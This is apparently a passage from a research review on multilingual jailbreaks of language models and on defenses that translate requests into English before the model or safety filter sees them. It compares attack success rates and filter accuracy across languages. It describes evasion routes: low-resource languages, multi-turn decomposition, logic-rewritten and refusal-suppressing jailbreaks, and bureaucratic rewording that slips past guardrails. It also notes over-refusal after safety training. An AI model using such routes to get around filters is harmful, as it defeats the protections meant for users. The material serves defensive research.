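The instruction beat Self-Defense on both models without any training. E-Proxy did far better than either method. Its 0.11% rate on Llama is about one harmful answer across the 945 low-resource requests. It also kept most of Llama's exam performance, whereas training on translated safety examples left the model scoring no better than guessing. After the mixed training, Llama scored well below chance, probably because it refused questions or didn't give a usable choice. DeepSeek's scores are less informative because it was only slightly better than guessing to begin with.

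The table shows how much the instruction improves safety but not how it affects multilingual usefulness, which the researchers couldn't measure because the instruction makes the model answer in English. E-Proxy's effect on usefulness is also uncertain, because an exam can't show whether a model trained on 500 identical refusals now refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. *How I Aligned Your Model* argues that a low attack success rate isn't enough if a model achieves it by refusing harmless requests, and checks for this by pairing each harmful prompt with a closely matched harmless one.

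Some developers can avoid retraining the model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models*, left the model unchanged and trained only a safety prompt made of numbers fed directly into the model instead of words. In Irish, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 57 of 100 AdvBench requests with no safety prompt, 56 with an ordinary written one and 14 with the trained one. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model normally couldn't use it, but the company could put a translator in front of the model.

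Translation also has an advantage in languages that safety training leaves out. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety data in English, Chinese and Korean and tested them on all ten MultiJail languages. With six existing training methods, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate fell to between 0% and 2% in English but stayed between 44% and 57% in Swahili, compared with 56% before training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same methods lowered the Swahili rate from 46% to between 19% and 38%.

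Yang's team proposed a method that resembles translation inside the model. A multilingual model's middle-layer activations group more by meaning than by language. A small classifier reads those activations and estimates whether the request is harmful, and the model is trained to use that estimate when it writes its answer. Without any Swahili safety data, the method reduced the success rate of Swahili attacks to 13% on Qwen and 8% on Llama. With a perfect external translator, attacks on the conventionally trained Qwen models should have succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, as they did in English, but Yang's team didn't include a translator in its comparison.

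### What English-only rates can and can't predict

None of the experiments so far put a separate machine translator between the user and the model. The English requests in the Llama and DeepSeek experiment were originals written by people. The English answers came from instructing the models to answer in English, and the two English-thinking prompts also relied on instructions. The reasoning experiment copied text from one run of a model into another, and the training methods changed the model itself.

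In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) tested a related defense, a guardrail in which a model rewrites each input as a plain English instruction. They recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the chatbot, and in their tests they used the same model for both jobs. They report that the guardrail significantly increased refusals of harmful inputs without making the models refuse more harmless ones. But it targets many kinds of disguise, including ciphers, text in images and requests split over several turns, as well as Welsh and Tamil. Because the rewriting does more than translate, these results don't show how well translation alone would work.

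That leaves the model's English attack success rate as the best guide, and the earlier formula for full English routing can turn it into a rough prediction. In Yang's tests, Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 4% in English and 56% in Swahili before any extra training. If the translator preserves the meaning of 90% of requests, routing would cut the Swahili rate from 56% to between 3.6% and 9.2%. The rate would be 3.6% if distorted requests never get harmful answers, and 9.2% if they get them as often as untranslated Swahili requests do.

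The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful-answer rates of 13% in English and 46% in Swahili, gives a final rate of 11.7% to 16.3%. Most of that comes from the model's harmful answers in English, which a better translator could do little to reduce. Both calculations assume the 90% figure, and no one has checked the predictions against a working pipeline.

The rate of unsafe answers in English also depends heavily on the test. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, but 35 (9.3%) to 375 requests in five other languages. Translation may still not remove the whole problem, because zero out of 75 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and the same model had a rate of 13% in English on MultiJail.

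Translation can also reverse the meaning of a request. In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), a question about how to "take advantage of" marginalized groups in business became a harmless question about using those groups' advantages when translated into Latvian. If a similar error occurred in translation into English, the chatbot would answer a question the user hadn't asked, and the answer would usually be safe.

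MultiJail's requests don't target a translator, but an attacker who knows that a service translates everything could write a jailbreak that survives translation. Like the English jailbreak scripts of 2023, some newer attacks don't need another language. Marx and Dunaiski tested conversations that spread a harmful goal over several turns, and in English the rate of harmful responses ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

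Translating prompts into English may do little to make the safest recent models safer. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives safety scores from 0 to 1 for 14 models on English requests and on a four-language set that includes the English ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. The other twelve scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language set, though three of them scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. Since English makes up a quarter of the larger set, the model's average in the other three languages was about 0.49. Such averages can still hide a large gap in one language.

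Researchers could easily test this directly by translating MultiJail's Swahili, Bengali and Javanese requests into English with an ordinary translator, giving the model only the English, translating its answers back, and having native speakers judge the translated answers. Running the human-written English requests through the same model would show how much of the remaining harm comes from translation errors.

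### How reliable are the measurements?

Most of these studies use an automatic judge, and many translate the answers before judging them. In the Llama and DeepSeek experiments, GPT-3.5 translated non-English answers into English, and LlamaGuard-7B, an early version of Meta's safety filter, labeled them. Because answers already in English skipped translation, part of the measured difference between English and Javanese answers could come from the translator. The true benefit of answering in English would be larger than reported if translation made harmful Javanese answers look harmless, and smaller if it made safe ones look harmful.

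Wang's team used ChatGPT to judge whether answers were safe, and checked its labels against those of human reviewers. In one comparison, ChatGPT labeled 13.6% of its own Hindi answers unsafe, while the reviewers labeled 9.3% unsafe. For English, the figures were 2.0% and 2.3%. The gap between Hindi and English was therefore 11.6 points by ChatGPT's labels and 7.0 by the reviewers'. Such errors distort comparisons between languages because they are more common in some languages than in others.

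Newer judges have similar problems. In Nawal's study, native speakers and GPT-4o gave the same score to 85% of English answers, 81% of Chinese answers and 78% of Hindi answers. The researchers had no native speakers of Igbo or Swahili, so they compared labels on the original answers with labels on two machine translations. All three labels matched for 60.3% to 85.5% of answers, depending on the language and experiment. The overall averages were steadier. When GPT-4o judged English translations of the commercial models' non-English answers instead of the originals, the share labeled harmful fell only from 57.4% to 56.3%.

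An answer can also be labeled harmless because the model failed to understand the request. The four smallest models in that study, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, correctly summarized the goal of 99.2% of harmful requests in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in the lower-resource languages. When they had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, an automatic audit classified 17.9% of their harmless answers as refusals. In most of the rest, the model complained about the language or produced nothing usable. Translating requests into English would remove that accidental protection. These models gave harmful answers more often in English (64.3%) than in the lower-resource languages (52.7%), so a perfect translator might have increased their rate of harmful answers.

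Answers that comply can also score as less harmful because they are less competent. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) scored the harmfulness of answers to elaborate role-play jailbreaks on a 100-point scale. When Llama-3.1-8B didn't refuse, its answers averaged 73 in English and 51 in other languages. The researchers also capped answer length. Many non-English scripts take more tokens to say the same thing, so the cap cut off more of those answers and made them look less harmful.

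Poor translation of the test requests can make measured attack success rates too high or too low. GPT-4o accepted 19 of 256 harmful requests in Latvian, but a native speaker found that two of the 19 had become harmless in translation, so the true number of failures was at most 17. In Marx and Dunaiski's multi-turn conversations, attack success rose by 28.6% in Xhosa and 30.6% in Zulu when human translators replaced Google Translate, so the machine-translated tests had made the models look safer than they were.

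## How well does an English safety filter work on translated requests?

In check-only translation, the chatbot still receives the original request, so the safety filter has to provide all the protection. An English filter usually does better on a translation than an off-the-shelf multilingual classifier does on the original text, but it makes many more mistakes on translations than on text written in English. The gain from translating seems to be smallest in languages with little training text, where chatbots were easiest to jailbreak.

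### Toxic posts in 17 languages

The broadest comparison used online posts, not requests to a chatbot. *Translate, then Detect*, a paper by Meta researchers, tested 27 pipelines on ten datasets of human-written posts in 17 languages. Human annotators had labelled the posts as toxic or harmless. The pipelines drew on five translators and nine classifiers. In some, the classifier read the original post, and in others it read an English translation.

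They evaluated most pipelines by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A toxicity classifier scores each post, and the service blocks posts with scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic posts but also blocks more harmless ones. The ROC curve plots the share of toxic posts caught against the share of harmless posts blocked at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a random toxic post scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

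A classifier has an advantage if its training data came from the same source as the test posts. Developers rarely have this advantage, because most languages have no labelled data of the right kind. The table below therefore separates classifiers with matching training data from those without it. It gives the best AUC for each approach and lists the languages by their number of documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text.

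| Language | Web documents (millions) | Original text, other training data | Original text, matching training data | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 20.6 | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
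| Thai | 35.9 | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 57.8 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Italian | 219.1 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| German | 427.7 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Translation beat the classifiers that lacked matching training data in 13 of 16 languages. It beat the classifiers that had matching data in three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish), and in French and Italian the scores were equal to two decimal places.

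The count of 13 wins makes translation look more reliable than it was. Four of those wins came from the six languages in which both approaches scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Five of those six languages come from a single dataset of comments in Indian languages, whose labels may not match what the classifiers had learned to treat as toxic. A win of 0.45 over 0.42 doesn't help a developer, because neither pipeline is good enough to deploy. Translation won in nine of the other ten languages, usually by a wide margin.

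Some of translation's lead could also be luck, because it had more chances to get a high score. The researchers reported the best combination in each language, and the translated posts could go through any of five translators and four classifiers that read English. The original posts had far fewer classifiers, often only one, in the six languages with scores below 0.5 and nearly all the others with little web text. Luck probably isn't the main reason for the lead, because translation still won in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers used the same multilingual classifier for both approaches.

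The study is good evidence that translating before classifying can work, but its scores don't give the miss rate of a chatbot's safety filter, because toxic posts differ from jailbreak requests. A toxic post is usually offensive in its wording, while a request for help with a weapon can be polite, and a classifier that has learned to spot insults would let it through. Slurs and taboo words often have no English equivalent, so translation may damage toxic posts more than it damages requests for instructions. But an attacker can choose wording that translates badly, which someone insulting a stranger has no reason to do.

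*PolyGuard* provides some evidence from text closer to what a chatbot handles. It translated prompts and answers from English into 16 languages and had speakers of each language label 50 originals and their translations as harmful or safe. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the majority labels for the originals and the translations agreed at 0.94, although individual annotators agreed with one another at only 0.46. Good translation therefore seems to change the label of very few texts. But all 16 languages are fairly well resourced, and the defense translates in the opposite direction, into English.

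### Why translation may help least where it is needed most

Meta's researchers also compared how much translation improved AUC across languages, using one English classifier for the translated posts and one multilingual classifier for the originals. The gain was larger in languages with more web text and in languages that the translator handled better.

Translation quality tends to be poorest in the languages where GPT-4's refusals were weakest in 2023, which are the ones this defense is meant to protect. If safety filters are less accurate on poor translations, translating every request would improve safety more in German than in Zulu. *Translate, then Detect* warns that the method could widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages.

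However, the evidence for the trend is weaker than it looks. The seven languages with the least web text are Amharic and the six whose scores were below 0.5. In those six, translating raised the best AUC by an average of about 0.03, compared with about 0.1 in the ten languages with better scores. The difference could be due to the amount of web text or to the odd results on one dataset, and the study's data aren't enough to tell which. Amharic has by far the least web text, but its translated posts had the highest score in the table.

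The pattern also reversed when the classifier was a general language model. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to label posts as toxic or harmless, once in the original language and once after translating them into English itself. Translation helped only slightly overall, but it helped in six of the seven low-resource languages. A small model that understands little Kannada presumably benefits more from reading English than a classifier trained on many languages does. Even so, a conventional classifier did better than Llama on the translated posts in six of those seven languages.

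This may explain a conflicting account of the study. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that translation outperforms direct multilingual classifiers, especially in low-resource languages. That matches the results for Llama as a judge, but the results for conventional classifiers were the opposite. Many chatbot filters, including Llama Guard, are adapted language models, so their results might resemble the judge's. No one appears to have tested this on harmful requests in languages with a wide range of resource levels.

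### Translators that refuse to translate

A translator built on a chatbot model keeps the chatbot's safety training, and such models don't reliably distinguish translating a threat from making one. In Meta's tests, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate toxic posts.

In a check-only pipeline, a translator's refusal can let a harmful request past the filter. If the translator replies in English that it can't help with the text, and the pipeline treats this reply as the translation, the filter labels the harmless reply safe and the original request goes through to the chatbot. This is more likely when the request is more obviously harmful.

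Meta's researchers tried to fix the problem by training Llama further on ordinary translation examples. A separate program that detects refusals then found fewer refusals in every language. When annotators checked a sample of the suspected refusals, all of those in Thai and German were real, but only 40% of those in Levantine Arabic were, so the program overcounts refusals in some languages. The retrained model produced a valid translation of every post that the annotators checked.

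The retrained translator refused less often, but this didn't always improve filtering. It raised the AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones, and sometimes lowered accuracy in low-resource languages. Accuracy may have dropped because further training can weaken a model's abilities in languages that the new examples don't cover.

A simpler solution is to use a conventional translation system, which isn't trained to refuse. NVIDIA's *CultureGuard* used Google's cloud translation service to translate a large set of harmful texts into eight languages. Google's service had performed best in internal tests on those languages and, unlike translators based on language models, didn't refuse harmful samples. *CultureGuard* also left GPT-4o out of a comparison of filters because that service's own safety checks blocked the test prompts.

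A translate-first pipeline could also treat a translator's refusal as a warning, provided that it can recognize refusals reliably. NVIDIA's researchers did something similar in the same comparison, labeling a text "unsafe" when Llama-3.1-405B declined to classify it. The Arabic result suggests that a refusal detector would raise some false alarms, and a cautious translator might also refuse harmless requests that mention violence or drugs.

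### How X-Guard's accuracy falls outside English

X-Guard was 70.38% accurate across 132 languages, compared with 97.20% in English. About 55% of the test texts were unsafe, so the 70.38% is only about 15 points higher than a filter would have scored by labelling every text unsafe.

Across the languages other than English, X-Guard missed 35% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 23% of safe ones, compared with 4% and 1% in English. Without a filter, a chatbot that gives harmful answers to 10% of Swahili requests would give 100 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. By the earlier formula for check-only translation, it would give 35 with a filter that misses 35% and 4 with one that misses 4%.

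The example is rough because Upadhayay and Behzadan tested X-Guard on answers, not requests. All the answers responded to harmful prompts, so even the safe ones dealt with sensitive subjects. Ordinary user questions would probably trigger fewer false alarms. But the test may have favoured X-Guard in other ways, because the test texts came from the same Google translation service as the translator's training data, and their labels came from the same panel of models that labelled the safety model's training data.

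X-Guard was also worse at identifying the type of harm in non-English texts. It assigned exactly the right set of harm categories to 36.8% of them, compared with 54.3% of English texts. This matters if a service responds differently to different harms, for example by showing a helpline to someone who writes about suicide.

The English filter can be compared directly with Llama Guard 3 in seven languages. Llama Guard 3 reads the original text and officially supports all seven. The table shows the share of texts each filter labelled correctly.

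| Language | X-Guard (reads a translation) | Llama Guard 3 8B (reads the original) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.97% | 72.80% |
| German | 82.77% | 79.00% |
| Portuguese | 81.56% | 80.20% |
| Thai | 80.96% | 75.00% |
| Italian | 73.09% | 80.40% |
| Spanish | 70.80% | 80.60% |
| French | 70.40% | 87.20% |

X-Guard scored higher than Llama Guard in four languages and lower in three, and its average was slightly lower (77.8% compared with 79.3%). It has 3.7 billion parameters, less than half as many as Llama Guard.

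X-Guard's safety model is nearly perfect on English text, but the full system was only 70.40% accurate on French. French is one of the easiest languages to translate into English, so a good translator should have brought that figure close to 97%. Most of the loss probably comes from X-Guard's own translator. Upadhayay and Behzadan describe the system as a proof of concept that needs more work before production use.

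X-Guard's clearest lead over Llama Guard was on the 100 sandwich-style texts, where it scored 83 to Llama Guard's 62. Llama Guard doesn't officially support any of the five languages in that test (Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese). The test is also small, and Upadhayay and Behzadan designed X-Guard to recognize this type of attack, so its lead might be smaller on other forms of language mixing.

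### Filters that read the original language

A developer can avoid translation errors by using a filter trained on many languages. PolyGuard, one such filter, was trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. The PolyGuard paper compares it with other filters on MultiJail. The table shows their F1 scores out of 100. Missed harmful requests and false alarms both lower the score.

| Filter | English requests | Multilingual requests |
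|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7B version) | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| Google's moderation service | 83.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 82.6 | 66.9 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 |
| MD Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 |

The English column approximates each filter's score on perfectly translated requests. MD Judge, an open filter, would rise from 38.5 to 91.2, above PolyGuard's score on the untranslated requests. PolyGuard would gain only 7.5 points, which an ordinary translator's errors could easily cancel out. Translation would therefore most help developers whose filter works well only in English.

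These scores don't measure how many harmless requests each filter would block, because MultiJail's creators chose only harmful requests. A filter that blocked everything would score very well. Scores also aren't comparable across papers. PolyGuard scored 86.4 on MultiJail in its developers' tests, 78 in a later comparison, and 93.7 in NVIDIA's tests, which used only the English, Arabic, Thai and Chinese requests.

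*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later compared 13 filters on the same datasets, including MultiJail and CSRT, a set of harmful requests that mix languages.

| Filter | MultiJail | CSRT (mixed languages) |
|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 85 | 81 |
| NVIDIA's CultureGuard filter | 85 | 79 |
| PolyGuard | 78 | 81 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 77 | 56 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 66 | 58 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63 | 61 |

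This comparison doesn't include X-Guard, but Llama Guard 3 allows an indirect one. X-Guard was about as accurate as Llama Guard in seven widely used languages, and the best filters here score about 20 points higher than Llama Guard, so they would probably also beat X-Guard in the languages they cover. It's much less clear which would do better in the many languages that X-Guard's translator covers and these filters don't.

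Zhao and colleagues trained their filter, BabelGuard, on their own benchmark. Guided by local AI regulations, a language model wrote the benchmark's requests directly in each of 13 languages or regional varieties, rather than translating them, and then reworded them to look like professional or bureaucratic inquiries. PolyGuard caught 67% of the plain unsafe requests but only 21% of the reworded ones, and Llama Guard 3's catch rate fell from 34% to 3%. BabelGuard-7B caught 97% of the reworded requests, but its training included similar examples and it received the relevant rule with each request. An OpenAI filter that also received the rule, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, caught 72%.

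Translating the requests into English probably wouldn't have helped the weaker filters much. The rewording hides the harmful purpose in any language, and some of the rules concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which general safety filters don't cover. The benchmark includes no low-resource languages, except perhaps under very loose definitions, so it provides little evidence about the languages where translation matters most.

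### Covering a hundred languages without translating

Few of these filters cover Hausa or Javanese. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to cover 100 languages with training data in only 13. XLM-R, a small multilingual model, represents related languages in similar ways, so they used its representations to sort the languages into eight groups. They then trained a filter on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, expecting the training to carry over to the other languages in the group.

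The larger version of the filter, with about half a billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 86.3 over six English test sets. In 11 languages that weren't in its training data, including Hausa, Javanese and Pashto, its averages ranged from 82.6 to 86.3. On a test set that mixes safe and unsafe texts, it scored 85.2 in English and 78.3 in Hausa, a wider gap.

All the non-English tests in that set of results were machine translations, as Bansal and Mishra acknowledge, and so was the filter's non-English training data. Text that Hausa speakers write themselves may be harder for the filter. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection that wasn't made by translating English tests, the filter's larger version scored only 56.8.

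Bansal and Mishra also came close to testing translation directly, using IndicSafe, a dataset in Indian languages with safety labels that reflect local norms. Both CREST filters scored about three points higher on an English version of the texts than on the originals. The larger filter rose from 81.8 to 84.9, and the smaller one from 80.5 to 83.7.

Switching to a different filter helped more. Most of the other filters couldn't process the Indian languages, so Bansal and Mishra tested them only on the English version. PolyGuard scored 91.4 and WalledGuard, an English-only filter about the same size as the larger CREST model, scored 88.1, both higher than CREST on the originals. Llama Guard scored 82.2, hardly better than CREST on the originals, and DuoGuard scored 76.3, so translation doesn't make up for a weaker filter. A live pipeline might also do worse if its translator were less accurate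 than the one used for IndicSafe's English version.

Alanova and colleagues tested a filter that needs neither a translator nor any training. They collected 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and used an existing multilingual model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The filter embeds each new request, whatever its language, and measures its similarity to every prompt in the collection. If the closest match is similar enough, the filter blocks the request.

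The filter works well against attacks that follow familiar templates. On one set of such attacks, it caught between 78.5% and 91.9% in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic when allowed to block at most 1% of safe requests. On NVIDIA's more varied Aegis dataset, it caught between 3.3% and 6.4%. It did no better on that dataset in English than in the other languages, so translation wouldn't have solved the problem. The filter missed those requests because they didn't resemble anything in its collection.

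The same experiments show why a good AUC isn't enough. On another dataset of attacks, the method had an AUC of 0.83 in English but caught only 25.6% of attacks under the 1% limit on false alarms. With a looser threshold, it caught 98.1% but wrongly blocked 80.1% of safe requests. The high AUC scores for translation in Meta's study could hide similar trade-offs, because AUC averages over thresholds that no real service would choose.

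### What commercial filters cover

Many companies rent a filter and can't retrain it, so they depend on the vendor's choice of languages. Cristóbal Sendín of the AI company ML6 led a test of four commercial filters, from Cisco, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. ML6's *Language is the weakest link in AI security* (2026) gives the example of a malicious prompt that a filter blocks 97 times out of 100 in English, less often in Dutch or German, and least often in less common languages.

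The underlying benchmark mainly tested Dutch. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) reports that it contained 80,000 Dutch-language prompts and that Cisco's filter came first, with an F1 score of 0.845. Dutch has plenty of training text, so the results suggest that even a well-resourced European language can be a weak point. They don't show how large the gap is in languages such as Zulu. Not all differences between vendors are failures of language understanding. AWS's filter was more permissive than the others, and the company confirmed that it prefers a smooth experience for developers to aggressive blocking.

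AWS's unusually detailed *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* separates the languages for which AWS has tuned and tested its models from those for which it has only tested them. The Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier's filters for harmful content and prompt attacks cover more than 80 languages and script variants, but AWS has tuned them for only 17. Swahili, Bengali and Javanese are among those it has tested without tuning.

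According to the documentation, "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported." The list of supported languages for harmful content and prompt attacks leaves out Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, the four low-resource languages in which Yong and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4. It also leaves out Amharic, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

Language support also varies by feature. AWS lets customers define topics that a chatbot must not discuss, and the Standard tier supports this feature in Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. A company could therefore ban a topic in Zulu while the same product's filter for harmful content remained ineffective in that language. The filter for specific words works only in English, French and Spanish. Translating a Zulu request into English first would let the company use all three features, though the translator could introduce errors.

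## Is English still the safest language to route requests through?

Full English routing requires a model that refuses harmful requests more reliably in English than in other languages. GPT-4 and ChatGPT did so in 2023, as do most models that researchers have tested since. But some recent commercial models give harmful answers more often in English than in Bengali or Swahili, and certain jailbreaks work best in English. Check-only translation is less affected because only the filter has to perform well in English.

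### A test of 16 commercial models

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford ran the largest test of this premise. They sent MultiJail's 315 requests, in all ten languages, to 16 commercial models from five developers. They ran each model at up to four settings, which mainly control how randomly it chooses words, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million answers for GPT-5.2 to grade. Two of the researchers also graded 300 of the answers, and their safety judgments matched GPT-5.2's 93% and 97% of the time.

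For 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest rate of harmful answers of all ten languages.

| Model family | Configurations | Harmful answers, all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

The 22 cases overlap heavily because a model usually behaves much the same at every setting. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models.

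Grok accounts for most of the effect. Across its 16 configurations, it gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The gap between English and Bengali was wider in the versions that answer without reasoning first (35.4% and 18.8%) than in those that reason first (10.0% and 6.8%). DeepSeek's rates were so low that the order of its languages matters much less. The GPT models mostly followed the 2023 pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

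If a developer with a perfect translator routed 1,000 harmful Bengali requests through English to the non-reasoning Grok models, the number of harmful answers would rise from about 188 to 354. With check-only translation, the chatbot's own rate would stay at about 188 per 1,000, and a filter would screen requests before they reached it.

Raw rates can mislead if some requests are harder to refuse in one language than in another, so the researchers also fitted an item response model, a tool from educational testing that treats each chatbot as a test-taker and each request as a question. In this model, the chance of a safe answer rises with the chatbot's overall robustness and falls with the difficulty of the request and the language. Another term measures how much each chatbot's safety in a given language differs from its safety in English. By this measure, Grok and DeepSeek were mostly safer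 outside English, while Claude and GPT were mostly less safe. The choice of baseline hardly matters, since between 19 and 22 configurations were still least safe in English when any of the other nine languages was used instead.

Grok could have looked safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand Bengali. To check, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read Grok's answers and flag any that showed it hadn't understood the language. It flagged 4.0% of the Javanese answers, 1.8% of the Swahili ones, and under 1% in Bengali and English. Leaving these out raised the harmful rate by less than one percentage point in each language, and English stayed at least six points above the others. The researchers also read 300 answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

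That makes incomprehension an unlikely explanation. The check can catch an answer that complains about the language or goes off topic, but it would miss a refusal triggered by one alarming word in a request Grok otherwise misread. The audit also covered only Grok.

The researchers repeated the experiment with requests from XSafety, the test set from *All Languages Matter*. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok ones had left it. The replication supports the general claim that English isn't always safest, but it also suggests that the answer for a particular model depends on the test. Developers therefore can't assume that the table's result for a model family will hold for their own users' requests.

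Nobody has explained the reversal. People wrote the requests in both test sets in English, so the requests might work better in English than in translation. Zhang and colleagues doubt this because every model received the same requests and only some model families did worst in English. They suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently. Most of the 16 models are small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not apply to the same developers' strongest models.

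English also produced the most consistent answers, an advantage that average rates don't show. When a configuration answered the same request ten times, it was least consistent in the low-resource languages, where it more often refused on some attempts and complied on others. Someone who keeps resending a refused request is therefore more likely to succeed in Javanese than in English, and routing through English would make this tactic somewhat less effective.

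### Results that still favor English

In Marx and Dunaiski's single-request test, all seven commercial models gave harmful answers less often in English than in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa or Zulu. DeepSeek had the highest rates of harmful answers, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. When the researchers spread a harmful goal over several turns, harmful answers became common in every language, including English.

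The single-request test used only 47 requests, so each harmful answer changes a rate by about two percentage points, and DeepSeek's 17.4% corresponds to eight answers. The difference in harmful answers between languages wasn't statistically significant, either across all the models (p = 0.089) or for any single model. The agreement among seven models is still some evidence that English was safer, though they all answered the same small set of requests.

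The sample was small because Marx and Dunaiski filtered strictly for translation quality. They translated MultiJail's requests with Google Translate, translated them back, and compared the result with the original English. They kept only requests that scored more than one standard deviation above the average on each of three measures. Bad translations are therefore unlikely to have caused the low rates, but requests that translate unusually well may not represent what users send.

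The two studies disagree even about the same model families. Grok and DeepSeek were safest in English in Marx and Dunaiski's test but least safe in English in the Stanford study. Differences in the models could explain this, since Marx and Dunaiski used Grok-3-mini and the Stanford researchers used versions of Grok 4. The choice of languages could also explain it, because Swahili is the only language besides English that both studies included. The Stanford result for Grok is much harder to attribute to chance because it is based on 315 requests with ten answers to each.

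*AIR-BENCH Live* offers a partial check on newer versions, but it includes no low-resource languages. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 for safety in English and about 0.53 on average in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, so it too was slightly less safe in English. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 both in English and over all four languages, so it showed no sign of the Stanford gap. The perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 don't measure the safety of the models themselves, because *AIR-BENCH Live* reports that the developers' moderation systems blocked every request before it reached them.

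English has a clearer advantage for small open models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports 35 cases where Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers only outside English. Of these, 24 came from "contextual" requests, which supply background material along with the question, though such requests made up only a third of the test. A pipeline would have to translate the background material too, and the longer text gives the translator more chances to make a mistake.

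### Jailbreaks that work better in English

All these comparisons use plainly worded requests. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages to see whether English remains safer when someone adds a jailbreak. It used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the 520 in AdvBench.

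They sent each request on its own and then with two kinds of jailbreak. One rewrites the request as an expression in formal logic. The other surrounds it with rules that discourage refusal and text an attacker has tuned to make the model comply. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that got harmful answers. The low-resource figures are averages over Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

| Model | Plain: English | Plain: low-resource | Logic: English | Logic: low-resource | Rules: English | Rules: low-resource |
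|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.8% | 61.0% | 59.8% | 15.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 36.3% | 80.0% | 27.2% | 99.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 30.2% | 59.5% | 38.5% | 99.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 49.7% | 74.0% | 37.5% | 94.5% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% | 40.2% | 66.5% | 43.2% | 47.5% | 84.8% |

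With plain requests, the four open models were far safer in English. Sonnet 4 was slightly less safe in English, but the difference came from only a handful of answers, and on AdvBench its rate of unsafe answers stayed below 2% in every language.

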